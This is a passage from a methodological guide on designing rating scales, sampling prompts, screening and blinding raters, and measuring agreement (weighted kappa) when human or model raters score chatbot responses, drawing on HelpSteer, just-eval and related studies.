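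In Jo and colleagues' own experiment, five models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 of the range on average, and moved about 20% of texts between low, middle and high. Some of this movement must come from rounding. A text that belongs at 0.3 of the range has to be scored at 0.5 on a three-point scale, which moves it from "low" to "middle" even though the model's judgment is the same. Whatever the cause, a study should not change its scale halfway through, because converting old scores with a formula does not make them comparable with new ones.

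### Describing the levels

The just-eval template that Lin and colleagues gave to GPT-4 describes only the two ends of each criterion. It then labels the points of every scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Wang and colleagues described every level in the HelpSteer guidelines. In paraphrase, the two scales for ease of following compare like this:

| Level | just-eval clarity (1 to 5) | HelpSteer coherence (0 to 4) |
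|---|---|---|
| Top | Clear and logically structured; "strongly agree" | Perfectly clear, with no contradictions |
| Second | "Agree" | Mostly clear, with one or two confusing places |
| Middle | "Neutral" | A little unclear, with some contradictions or hard passages |
| Fourth | "Disagree" | Mostly hard to follow, with some clear parts |
| Bottom | Disjointed or confusing; "strongly disagree" | Incomprehensible |

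The just-eval template contains no statement to agree or disagree with, so its labels have nothing to refer to. A rater can guess that 5 is good, but "neutral" has no obvious meaning for clarity. GPT-4 may have interpreted "neutral" as "doesn't apply" when it gave the refusal to suggest a murder-mystery twist a 3 for factuality. Lin and colleagues did not test other labels, so nobody knows how much these labels affected the scores.

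Adding a statement, such as "The response is clear", would fix the grammar but create other problems. Revilla and colleagues point out that some people tend to agree with any statement. Disagreement can also be ambiguous, since a rater who disagrees that "the response is a suitable length" may think it too short or too long. Revilla and colleagues cite research in which questions whose options named the possible answers directly had 20% higher quality than agree-disagree questions.

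Lin and colleagues' own safety template avoids the fault. Its levels run from "highly unsafe" to "completely safe", and each has a short explanation. For instance, a response that gives general information without harmful specifics gets a 4.

The bottom of a scale needs as much care as the top, especially if some models may produce gibberish. In just-eval, a confusing answer and gibberish both fit the description of a 1, but HelpSteer's coherence scale gives them different scores.

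*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024), a method for predicting human ratings of conversations, defines some of its rating levels by things raters can count. On conciseness, a conversation scores 1 if all the assistant's turns could have been shorter, 2 if more than half could, 3 if half or fewer could, and 4 if every turn was concise. Two raters who disagree can go through the turns and find the ones they judged differently, which is harder to do with a level labelled "fairly concise".

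These options measure how often a fault occurs, not how bad it is, so a turn with one unnecessary word counts as much as one with five unnecessary paragraphs. They also don't work for short conversations. A two-turn conversation can't score 2, and a one-turn conversation can only score 1 or 4. To rate a single response, a team would have to count paragraphs or sentences instead of turns.

The same rubric contains weaker questions. One on redundancy distinguishes "some" redundant elements from "a few", terms many people would use interchangeably. Another, on whether the number of exchanges was appropriate, has the options 1 for too many, 2 for too few and 3 for about right. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers aren't in order. If half the conversations had too many exchanges and half had the right number, the average would be 2, the score for too few.

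There is little evidence that describing every level improves ratings. HelpSteer2's raters had a description for every level, but their weighted kappa was at first only 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. Wang and colleagues raised these to 0.706 and 0.387 by settling unclear cases (such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation), dropping unreliable raters, and keeping only the three ratings that agreed most, so the clarifications don't explain the whole increase. Jo and colleagues found that rubrics did not make model raters steadier across scales, but their rubrics split each quality into parts and did not describe the levels.

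Descriptions of the scale points are still worth writing because a team can correct them. If one rater gives a response a 2 and another gives it a 4, the team can find the sentence they read differently and rewrite it.

### Yes/no questions and graded scales

A yes/no question is easier to answer consistently, but it discards information. For example, the answer to "Is everything in this response true?" is "no" whether the response misspells a name or invents a biography.

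In *Autorubric*, a paper on a software framework for scoring with model raters, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used both yes/no and graded criteria. They had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 artificial chatbot conversations and compared its scores with reference labels. On factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, its scores matched the labels 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, which included helpfulness and naturalness, they matched only 38 to 58% of the time but were within one level 85 to 93% of the time.

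The raw agreement percentages make yes/no questions look much better than they are, since guessing is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Corrected for chance, agreement was higher on naturalness (0.719) than on factual accuracy (0.642), though the two figures were calculated with different versions of kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking scale types based on these results.

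A yes/no question suits a quality that is either present or absent, such as whether the response is in the language the user asked for. If raters often want to qualify a "yes", the criterion needs a scale with more than two levels.

### "Not applicable" and "cannot tell"

A rating form needs a "cannot tell" button as well as a "not applicable" button, because a criterion can apply to a response that the rater doesn't know enough to judge.

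People rarely volunteer that they don't know. The European Social Survey never offers "don't know" as an option, and interviewers record it only if someone says it unprompted. Revilla and colleagues report that usually fewer than 2% of answers are "don't know". Simms thinks that unsure people often pick the middle number instead, which adds noise. If a rating form has no "cannot tell" button, some raters who cannot tell will probably give a 3.

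A "not applicable" option works best when raters can see on the screen whether to use it. Hashemi and colleagues told raters to answer "NA" to four questions about citations if the conversation contained no references, and left the "NA" answers out of the data.

The team also has to decide how "cannot tell" affects totals. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can skip such a criterion or count it as zero, among other choices. If a response meets three of four equally weighted criteria and the rater can't judge the fourth, it scores 100% if the fourth is skipped and 75% if it counts as zero. With human raters, it is better to send the response to someone who can judge that criterion, and to report how often that happened.

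### One response at a time or two in sequence

Raters for the first HelpSteer dataset scored each response independently. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses. Scoring four responses to a prompt takes four ratings, while comparing every pair takes six judgments.

HelpSteer2 switched to rating two responses in sequence, which also makes careless raters easier to spot, and cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce raters' mental load. The paper doesn't report how much rating in sequence helped on its own. The change fits older evidence that people find it hard to score texts in isolation. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* cites a 2007 study in which raters took longer and agreed less when giving Likert scores than when ranking texts.

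Scoring responses in sequence risks a contrast effect. A mediocre response may get a 4 after a terrible one and a 2 after an excellent one, so its score no longer depends only on the level description. If a study always pairs model A with a weak model and model B with a strong one, A gets an unfair advantage. Scoring in sequence is still the better default, as long as the team varies which models appear together, randomises which response comes first and records the order. The team can measure the contrast effect by having a small share of the responses scored in isolation.

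### Ceiling effects

HelpSteer2's coherence scores average 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the first HelpSteer. If every score is a whole number, an average of 3.64 means that at least 64% of responses got the maximum. Lin and colleagues report a more extreme result, in which GPT-4, acting as the rater, gave two 2023 versions of GPT-4 an average of 4.99 out of 5 for clarity. Each version lost about eight points in total across 800 responses.

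Scores this high can't separate good models. Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, averaged 4.85 on clarity, only 0.14 below the two GPT-4 versions. On depth it averaged 4.04, 0.53 below the better of the two.

A ceiling also distorts other statistics. When nearly every response is coherent, coherence explains less of the variation in helpfulness. The correlation between the two fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, but that doesn't mean readers stopped caring about coherence.

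Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can also be low when most responses get the same score. Suppose two raters each give a 4 to 90% of responses and a 3 to the rest. They would match on 82% of responses by chance, so if they actually match on 84%, kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. This probably explains part of why coherence had the lowest kappa of the five criteria in HelpSteer2.

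A ceiling is less of a problem in a study that looks for damage, because scores near the top have plenty of room to fall. In Lin and colleagues' test, the base model Llama-2-7B averaged 3.83 for clarity when given the question without any examples. A ceiling can still hide slight damage, since a response may get noticeably clumsier and earn a 5 anyway.

Harder prompts are the most obvious remedy, but they need more expert raters and more time per response, and the scores no longer describe ordinary use. They also don't help every criterion, because a model can answer a hard question clearly and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose complex prompts for HelpSteer2 and gave the most complex group double weight, yet coherence still averaged 3.64.

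Another remedy is to use more of the scale for good responses. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) does this with a five-level scale: 3 is "good" (the text gets its message across effectively), 4 is "very good" (it is clear and well organised, with few errors) and 5 is "excellent" (it is exceptionally clear). Two people used the scale to rate 300 machine-written continuations of texts, with a weighted kappa of 0.324. Their ratings were within one point of each other 82.7% of the time, compared with 52% expected from choosing levels at random. Finer upper levels only help if raters can tell them apart, and "exceptionally" gives them little guidance. Using more levels for good responses also leaves fewer levels for distinguishing bad ones, which a study of broken responses needs to do.

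Counting faults gives more detail than scoring. The survey *Text Generation* (2024) objects that a Likert score doesn't show which part of a text has the problem, and describes Scarecrow, a framework in which crowd workers mark several types of error. A count separates a response with one confusing sentence from a response with four, even if both would get a 4 for clarity. But marking takes longer than scoring, raters overlook faults, and long responses contain more of them, so the team has to report faults per hundred words as well. A count also can't separate responses that have no faults. A sensible compromise is to have raters score every response and mark faults only in a random sample.

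### Checking that raters use the levels in order

On a five-level scale, responses rated 3 should be better than those rated 2. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested whether this holds for model raters. They used social media comments that people had rated for hate speech, but the method applies to any scale with ordered levels, including those for chat responses.

Nine language models rated 5,990 comments on ten questions, nine of which had five levels. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a Rasch model, which places comments, questions and raters on a common scale. It also estimates a threshold for each step between neighbouring levels, the point at which a rater is equally likely to choose either level. The thresholds should rise from step to step. If the step from 3 to 4 has a lower threshold than the step from 2 to 3, no comment will have 3 as its most likely score.

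The thresholds were in order for four questions, including those on sentiment and respect. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they followed no overall order. Yet the models agreed well with one another, with an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.758 on violence. Raters can agree this well if most comments clearly belong at one end of the scale, even when the middle levels don't help to tell comments apart.

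People had trouble with these scales too. To analyse the human ratings, the researchers merged levels on eight of the ten questions, and reduced dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two levels each.

A team can run a simpler check in a spreadsheet. For each level of a criterion, count how often raters chose it, then average the overall scores that *other* raters gave to the same responses. Using other raters matters because of the halo effect: one person's overall impression can pull all of that person's scores the same way. Invented results for 500 clarity scores might look like this:

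| Clarity score | Times chosen | Average overall score from other raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 55 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 160 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 215 | 4.5 |

Here, responses rated 3 are, if anything, slightly worse than those rated 2, and raters seldom chose 3. With only 30 cases, the reversal could be due to chance, so the next step is to read those responses. If raters used 2 and 3 for the same faults, the team can merge the two levels in the analysis and rewrite them before the next study.

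The counts matter as much as the averages, because a level can have a sensible average and still be almost unused. The scale isn't always the cause, since a model that either works normally or collapses into repetition produces few middling responses. Merging levels in that case would discard a distinction that raters might need for another model.

### Rewriting a factuality scale

Here is a weak scale of a common type:

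- 5: Completely accurate and complete
- 4: Mostly accurate
- 3: Partly accurate, or missing important information
- 2: Mostly inaccurate
- 1: Completely inaccurate

Suppose a user asks what internal temperature makes roast chicken safe to eat and where to put the thermometer. Response A is "74 °C (165 °F)." Response B says to put the thermometer into the thickest part of the thigh without touching bone, warns that undercooked chicken can carry salmonella, adds that clear juices don't prove the meat is safe, and recommends taking the bird out at 54 °C (130 °F).

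Response A is true but answers only half the question, so it gets a 3 for factuality. Response B could make someone ill, but it gets a 4 because it makes several true claims and one false one, which fits "mostly accurate".

The scale mixes truth with completeness, as HelpSteer's correctness scale does, and the word "mostly" leads raters to count errors without considering how serious they are. The rewritten version begins with this instruction: "Judge only the claims the response makes about the real world. Ignore anything it leaves out. An error is serious if acting on it could cause harm or a costly mistake."

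| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every checkable claim is true |
| 4 | One minor error |
| 3 | Two or more minor errors, none of them serious |
| 2 | One serious error, but everything the user asked about is answered truthfully or left out |
| 1 | A false answer to something the user asked, or two or more serious errors |
| Not applicable | The response makes no checkable claim |
| Cannot tell | The rater could not settle a claim that would change the score |

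Response A now gets a 5 for factuality and loses points under completeness. Response B gets a 1 for factuality because the temperature the user asked for is wrong.

The new scale still needs a trial on real responses, because raters will disagree about which errors are serious. It also favours short responses, which have fewer chances to contain a minor error. A team comparing models whose responses differ greatly in length should therefore report the share of responses scoring 1 or 2 alongside the average.

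## Selecting prompts and raters, and measuring agreement

Even with a good scale, a study's average scores depend on which prompts the models answer and who rates the responses. A team should choose both before collecting scores, then check how closely the raters agree.

### Sampling the prompts

In a random sample of prompts from real conversations, a few popular kinds of request will dominate, and many prompts will be easy. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues corrected for both. More than 95% of their prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. The raters were fluent in English but had no expertise in programming, so the team first removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code.

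They then sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics with BERTopic, a program that groups similar texts, and sampled evenly across the topics. A language model scored each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5 by how many instructions and constraints it contained. The team weighted levels 1 to 4 equally and gave level 5 double weight, so if every level had enough prompts, a third of the sample was at level 5.

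The average score on a sample like this no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose a model averages 4.6 on simple prompts and 3.4 on hard ones, and 80% of its real traffic is simple. A sample with equal numbers of simple and hard prompts averages 4.0, but weighting the scores by traffic gives 4.36. The first figure is better for finding weaknesses and the second for predicting what users will experience. A team that records the topic and complexity of each prompt can calculate both.

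About 29% of HelpSteer2's prompts are conversations with several turns. The team kept the users' messages but had its own model rewrite the assistant's earlier replies, because other companies' licences might have restricted use of the originals. In a comparison of models, every model should get the same earlier turns. Otherwise, a model's bad first answer can also make the user's second question fit the conversation less well.

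Prompts also go out of date. ShareGPT's conversations end in April 2023. For the general and science prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a newer collection, WildChat, which runs to April 2024. They suspect that ShareGPT's users made simpler requests because they had learned to expect little from the models of the time. Both collections are now old, so a team testing a current model should add recent requests from the people who will use it.

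### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

With a budget for 600 ratings, a team could have one person rate the responses to 600 prompts or three people rate the responses to 200. Suppose there are *N* prompts with *K* ratings each, and every rating has its own independent error. The expected squared error of a model's average score is then

σ²ₚ/*N* + σ²ᵣ/(*N* × *K*),

where σ²ₚ is the variance between prompts and σ²ᵣ is the variance between ratings of the same response. The budget fixes *N* × *K*, so the second term is the same for both plans. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, which favours 600 prompts with one rating each.

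*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real data. System rankings were consistently more stable when raters scored a full set of documents once than when they scored half as many documents twice.

Two other papers favour more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends combining more ratings per item with statistics that are sensitive to the whole distribution of scores. The choice of statistic probably explains much of the conflict, because a single rating can contribute to an average but can't show whether people disagreed about a response.

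The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true if three people do all the rating and one of them is harsh. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), a guide to human evaluation, lists small groups of raters and small test sets among the main causes of results that nobody can reproduce. For a study that compares average scores, a reasonable plan is to collect one or two ratings for most responses and at least three for a random subset used to measure agreement, with the work spread over as many qualified raters as the team can train.

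### Blinding and random order

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response, and they should see responses in random order so that tiredness and contrast with the previous response affect all models about equally. Wang and colleagues did this in a small evaluation for the first HelpSteer paper, in which twelve volunteers ranked three models' responses to each prompt. To limit fatigue, each volunteer handled only 20 of the 80 prompts.

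A team can check pairwise comparisons for position bias by averaging the verdicts. On HelpSteer3-Preference's scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3, the average was −0.003, so neither position had an advantage overall. For code, the average was −0.128, which favours the first response. Wang and colleagues reasonably consider such biases small, but with 8,857 code pairs, this one is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either raters favoured the response they read first, or better models appeared first more often. Randomising the order would have prevented the latter.

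Blinding is needed because people's expectations strongly affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models, with a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of the GPT and Claude families. Beforehand, participants read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 participants, the page was accurate. Another 54 read about a stronger model than the one they would use ("oversold"), and the last 54 read about a weaker one ("undersold").

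| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | Effect size, oversold against undersold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect.

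Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Afterwards, oversold participants had lowered their ratings and undersold participants had raised theirs, but the gap between the groups didn't fully close. The strongest model in a family can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold, so the oversold participants had used weaker models on average, which makes the remaining gap more notable.

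The model's real strength had a significant effect on the quality of what participants produced, as scored by GPT-5 (standardised effect 0.44), but the description did not (0.14, *p* = 0.28). The description may still have had a small effect, because GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters.

The effect sizes in the table measure expectations before use, not how many points a famous name adds to a response's score. Participants also rated their general impression of a model, whereas a rater in a multi-criteria study scores one response against written descriptions of each score level. Those descriptions may well reduce the effect of a famous name, but the experiment didn't test them. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring what people expect of it.

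Raters may recognise a model by its style or because it introduces itself, even when its name is hidden. HelpSteer2's raters skipped prompts about the assistant's own identity, which removes the most obvious clue. A team can also ask raters at the end to guess which model wrote a few of the responses. If they guess much better than chance, the team should report it. Whoever answers the raters' questions during the study shouldn't know which model wrote each response either.

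### Screening raters

Rating projects have used very different entry tests and numbers of raters:

| Project | Raters | Entry requirements | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Instruct, Mechanical Turk group | 16 | More than 85% of scores within one point of the reference on 17 examples | 2 per response |
| HelpSteer | About 200 | English check, training course and a test on 35 responses | 1 per response |
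| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | Based on HelpSteer's | 3 to 5 per response |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 | A relevant degree, software experience or language fluency for specialist prompts | 3 to 5 per pair |

For HELM Instruct, Zhang and colleagues began with 19 workers who had done well in an earlier study, and 16 passed the test. The one-point tolerance is sensible because careful people often differ by a point, but it makes some tests easy to pass without reading the responses. A rater who always answers 4 is within one point whenever the reference score is 3, 4 or 5. On a criterion such as understandability, where most responses score near the top, this rater could be within tolerance on nearly every item. A test set therefore needs plenty of responses that deserve a 1 or a 2, and the team should check that no constant answer would pass.

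An entry test also can't catch a rater who becomes careless later. For HELM Instruct, workers recruited by Scale AI had to stay accurate on hidden test items throughout the project, while the team monitored the Mechanical Turk workers and gave them personal feedback. *ConSiDERS* distinguishes attention checks, which find people who aren't reading, from "exam sets" with known answers, which find people who lack the training or skill. A study needs both, because an attentive rater may still misunderstand the rubric.

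Pay affects attention as well. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $22.80 an hour if they rated one response a minute. An average HelpSteer2 response, about 1,500 characters long, takes roughly a minute just to read. Workers who rated carefully would have earned less per hour, so a team that pays per response should time a few careful raters before it sets the rate.

Repeating some items shows whether raters agree with themselves. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts score a drug-discovery assistant's answers on four criteria with three levels each. Five of the 35 items were duplicates, and the experts gave the same score the second time in 82% of cases. A team can hardly expect two different raters to agree much more often than raters agree with themselves. Five duplicates give only a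 rough estimate, but including them adds little work.

Using many raters prevents any one person's habits from dominating, but it makes those habits harder to measure. HelpSteer2's raters scored about 75 examples each on average, and any given pair of raters seldom scored the same ones. Severity correction, covered under the analysis of scores, works much better when raters have scored some of the same examples, so a team should give every rater a small common set.

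### Ordinary raters and experts

Experts and crowd workers can disagree so much that a study's conclusion depends on which group it uses. In SummEval, a dataset in which both groups rated the same text summaries, their scores hardly correlate. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that the experts' scores varied mainly with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowd workers' scores varied mainly with the source article. The crowd workers' scores were therefore of little use for finding the best system.

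*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that the crowd workers' most common score was 4 on all four criteria, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion. On factual consistency, Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was −0.35, worse than chance. Alpha can fall because one group scores more harshly than the other, so that figure alone doesn't prove that the crowd ranked the summaries badly. The two groups' scores were also uncorrelated, which is stronger evidence because correlation ignores overall severity.

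Ordinary raters did better on chatbots' emotional support in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). The study rated how far responses soothed users, helped them see their situation differently and endorsed what they said:

| Agreement | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two ordinary raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average ordinary rating and average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

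The middle row uses a different agreement statistic from the other two, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, individual ordinary raters were very noisy, and averaging their ratings recovered a fair amount of what the experts saw.

Averaging crowd workers' ratings doesn't correct a misunderstanding they share. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at responses that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. That threshold is low, but the workers' explanations also suggested that they often missed the context.

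If a chatbot is for the public, ordinary readers are the right judges of whether its explanations are easy to follow, because an expert may not notice an undefined term. Experts should judge factuality and completeness on specialist prompts. A study can therefore have ordinary raters score clarity and length, and experts score the other criteria.

### Raters who use chatbots

Some people hired as human raters secretly ask a chatbot for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The true share of affected studies may be higher, since more experienced researchers reported seeing such answers more often. The paper also cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers use language models to produce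 text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for research, admitted using them for open questions.

These figures are for written answers, and the share of scores that come from chatbots may be different. Raters are less tempted to use a chatbot for a score, because clicking a 4 takes less effort than writing a paragraph. But chatbot use is harder to detect in scores. The two signs that researchers in the survey mentioned most were AI-like writing and suspiciously fast work, and only speed can be checked when a rater gives just a score.

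If raters have the same chatbot score the responses for them, their scores will agree closely, and a team that doesn't detect this may mistake the agreement for reliability. A model rater tested against those scores would also seem to match human judgment better than it does.

HelpSteer3-Preference's rules banned language models but encouraged web searches for checking facts. Raters also had to justify each verdict in 10 to 50 words, which gives a team written reasons to inspect. Morabito and colleagues put a button on each page that people couldn't see but automated browsing software could find, and planted hidden keywords that would show up if someone copied the page into the chat. Neither method detects a rater who reads a language model's score from a phone.

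Supervised sessions are the surest way to keep raters from using chatbots to score, at least for the common set that every rater scores. For remote work, a team can also have a few popular chatbots score the same responses and look for raters whose scores match one chatbot's far more closely than they match other people's. A match is a reason to talk to the rater, but it doesn't prove cheating. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that unreliable signals can lead researchers to punish honest workers.

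### How weighted kappa works

Weighted kappa, as noted earlier, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A simple percentage of matching scores does neither.

Let *O*ᵢⱼ be the share of responses that get score *i* from the first rater and *j* from the second. Let *E*ᵢⱼ be the share expected if the two raters used each score as often as they actually did but picked responses at random. If the first gives a 4 to 95% of responses and the second gives a 3 to 5%, the expected share for that combination is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Weighted kappa is

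*κ* = 1 − ( Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ ) / ( Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)².

The sums run over all pairs of scores. Each pair's weight is the square of the difference between the two scores, so an exact match has a weight of 0, a one-point difference a weight of 1, and a four-point difference a weight of 16. Wang and colleagues used these quadratic weights for the HelpSteer2 figures. Kappa is 1 if the raters always match, about 0 if they match no better than chance, and negative if they do worse.

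Suppose two raters score 100 responses on a five-point scale. Both give a 4 to 90 of them. On another five, the first rater gives a 4 and the second a 3, and on the last five it is the other way round. In a second study, the raters disagree just as often, but their matching scores are evenly split between 3 and 4:

| | Both give 4 | Both give 3 | One gives 4, the other 3 | Exact agreement | Disagreement expected by chance | Kappa |
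|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores crowded at 4 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| Scores evenly split | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the first study, each rater gives 95 responses a 4 and five responses a 3. By chance, they would disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the responses. They actually disagree on 10%, so kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. In the second study, they would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, of the responses, so kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. All the disagreements are by one point, so an unweighted kappa would give the same results.

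The negative value reflects a real problem, even though the raters agree 90% of the time. They never gave a 3 to the same response, so there is no evidence that either can tell a 3 from a 4. Two people who each gave a 3 to five random responses without reading them would agree about as often.

This happens in real studies too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on all 14 items, but the reported kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical. The second paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high in such cases. AC1 is about 0.90 for the crowded example above, but it would be just as high for the two people who didn't read the responses.

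Kappa can also make raters look more reliable than they are. If ten responses of gibberish were added to the first study and both raters gave each one a 1, weighted kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.94, although the raters would be no better at telling a 3 from a 4. Researchers studying broken responses will often have such obvious failures in their sample, so they should calculate kappa separately for the usable responses.

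Pooling criteria has a similar effect. Granqvist and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, and got 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three criteria. Pooling all four gave 0.54, although the separate values average at most 0.36. Pooling also makes it harder to see how much the experts disagreed about whether the assistant kept to its intended role. One expert marked 1 answer out of 30 as falling short, while another marked 13.

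No single number is enough to describe agreement, so for each criterion a team should report weighted kappa, how often raters' scores matched exactly, how often they were within one point of each other, and how often raters used each level.

### HelpSteer2's agreement figures

Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
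|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Clearer guidelines explain only part of the rise from the first row to the second. The new guidelines covered difficult cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and should make future ratings more consistent. But the team also discarded ratings that disagreed with others. Three people first rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept only the three ratings that were closest together.

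Suppose the first three raters score a response 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness on the 0-to-4 scale, and the two extra raters score it 1 and 3. The team keeps 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.3, while all five scores average 2.2. The remaining raters appear to agree, even though two of the five found the response nearly useless.

Selection like this can produce high agreement even when raters score at random. If five people score every response at random, with all five levels equally likely, the expected kappa between any two of them is 0. If a team then keeps only the three closest scores for each response, weighted kappa among those scores is about 0.82, higher than any figure in the table. Selection had much less effect on HelpSteer2's figures, because its responses had 3.41 raters on average, so at most about a fifth of them can have had five. The published figures don't show how much of the gain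 came from clearer guidelines.

In the last step, the team dropped both responses to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the data. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which is closely tied to it, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, as one would expect from a filter based on helpfulness. Over the whole project, the team and its supplier excluded about half of all ratings.

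Filtering suits HelpSteer2's purpose, since a reward model learns better from consistent examples. But 0.791 measures agreement only among the ratings that were kept, and a new team that follows the same guidelines and keeps every rating is unlikely to match it. For helpfulness, a figure between 0.465 and 0.706 is more realistic. The 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference calls for the same caution, because the team again kept the three closest verdicts and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart. Specialist raters didn't visibly raise agreement in that dataset, where kappa after filtering was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, compared with 0.896 for general prompts.

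### Keeping disagreement as information

Some disagreement between raters is error, and some reflects real differences between them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first noise and the second signal. Noise comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and a team should reduce it. Signal comes from tasks where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and the paper recommends recording and analysing it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts differ in this way too, so hiring better-qualified raters won't remove all of the disagreement.

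*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the ratings discarded from HelpSteer2 and assumed each rater preferred the response they scored as more helpful. Raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, and weighted kappa for these preferences was only 0.389. In a second dataset, MultiPref, raters clearly disagreed in 39% of pairs.

The researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in 50 of the disputed pairs from each collection. A disagreement could have several causes. In HelpSteer2, length was a cause in 44% of the pairs, formatting in 32%, and an ambiguous prompt in 22%. One ambiguous prompt tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other displays a command line and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so training the raters would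 not settle which is better.

Errors in the responses contributed to the disagreement in 24% of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the researchers agreed moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.58. They still suggest that removing outlying scores discards many honest opinions. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on such data picked winners almost as confidently when people disagreed as when they agreed.

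Deleting outliers is most dangerous when one rater has noticed something the others missed. If a fluent medical answer gets 5, 5 and 1 for factuality because only the third rater looked up the dose, a rule that drops outliers removes the only correct score. The same can happen when a response breaks down near the end and two of the three raters stop reading early.

It is safer to remove raters than individual ratings, and to do so only for reasons fixed in advance, such as failing hidden test items or working impossibly fast. The team should calculate kappa before any filtering and publish every score that remains afterward. It should read a random sample of responses whose scores differ by two points or more, along with any reasons the raters gave. If an unclear rule caused the difference, the team should rewrite it. If one rater found an error that the others missed, someone qualified should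 check it and correct the other scores. If raters want different things, such as a shorter or longer answer, the team should report the split, because an average of 3 could also mean everyone found the response mediocre.

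## Having people rate factuality

A rater can judge clarity from the response alone, but to judge factuality, they have to know the answer already or look it up. Raters who do neither can still give a score, but it measures how true the response seems to them.

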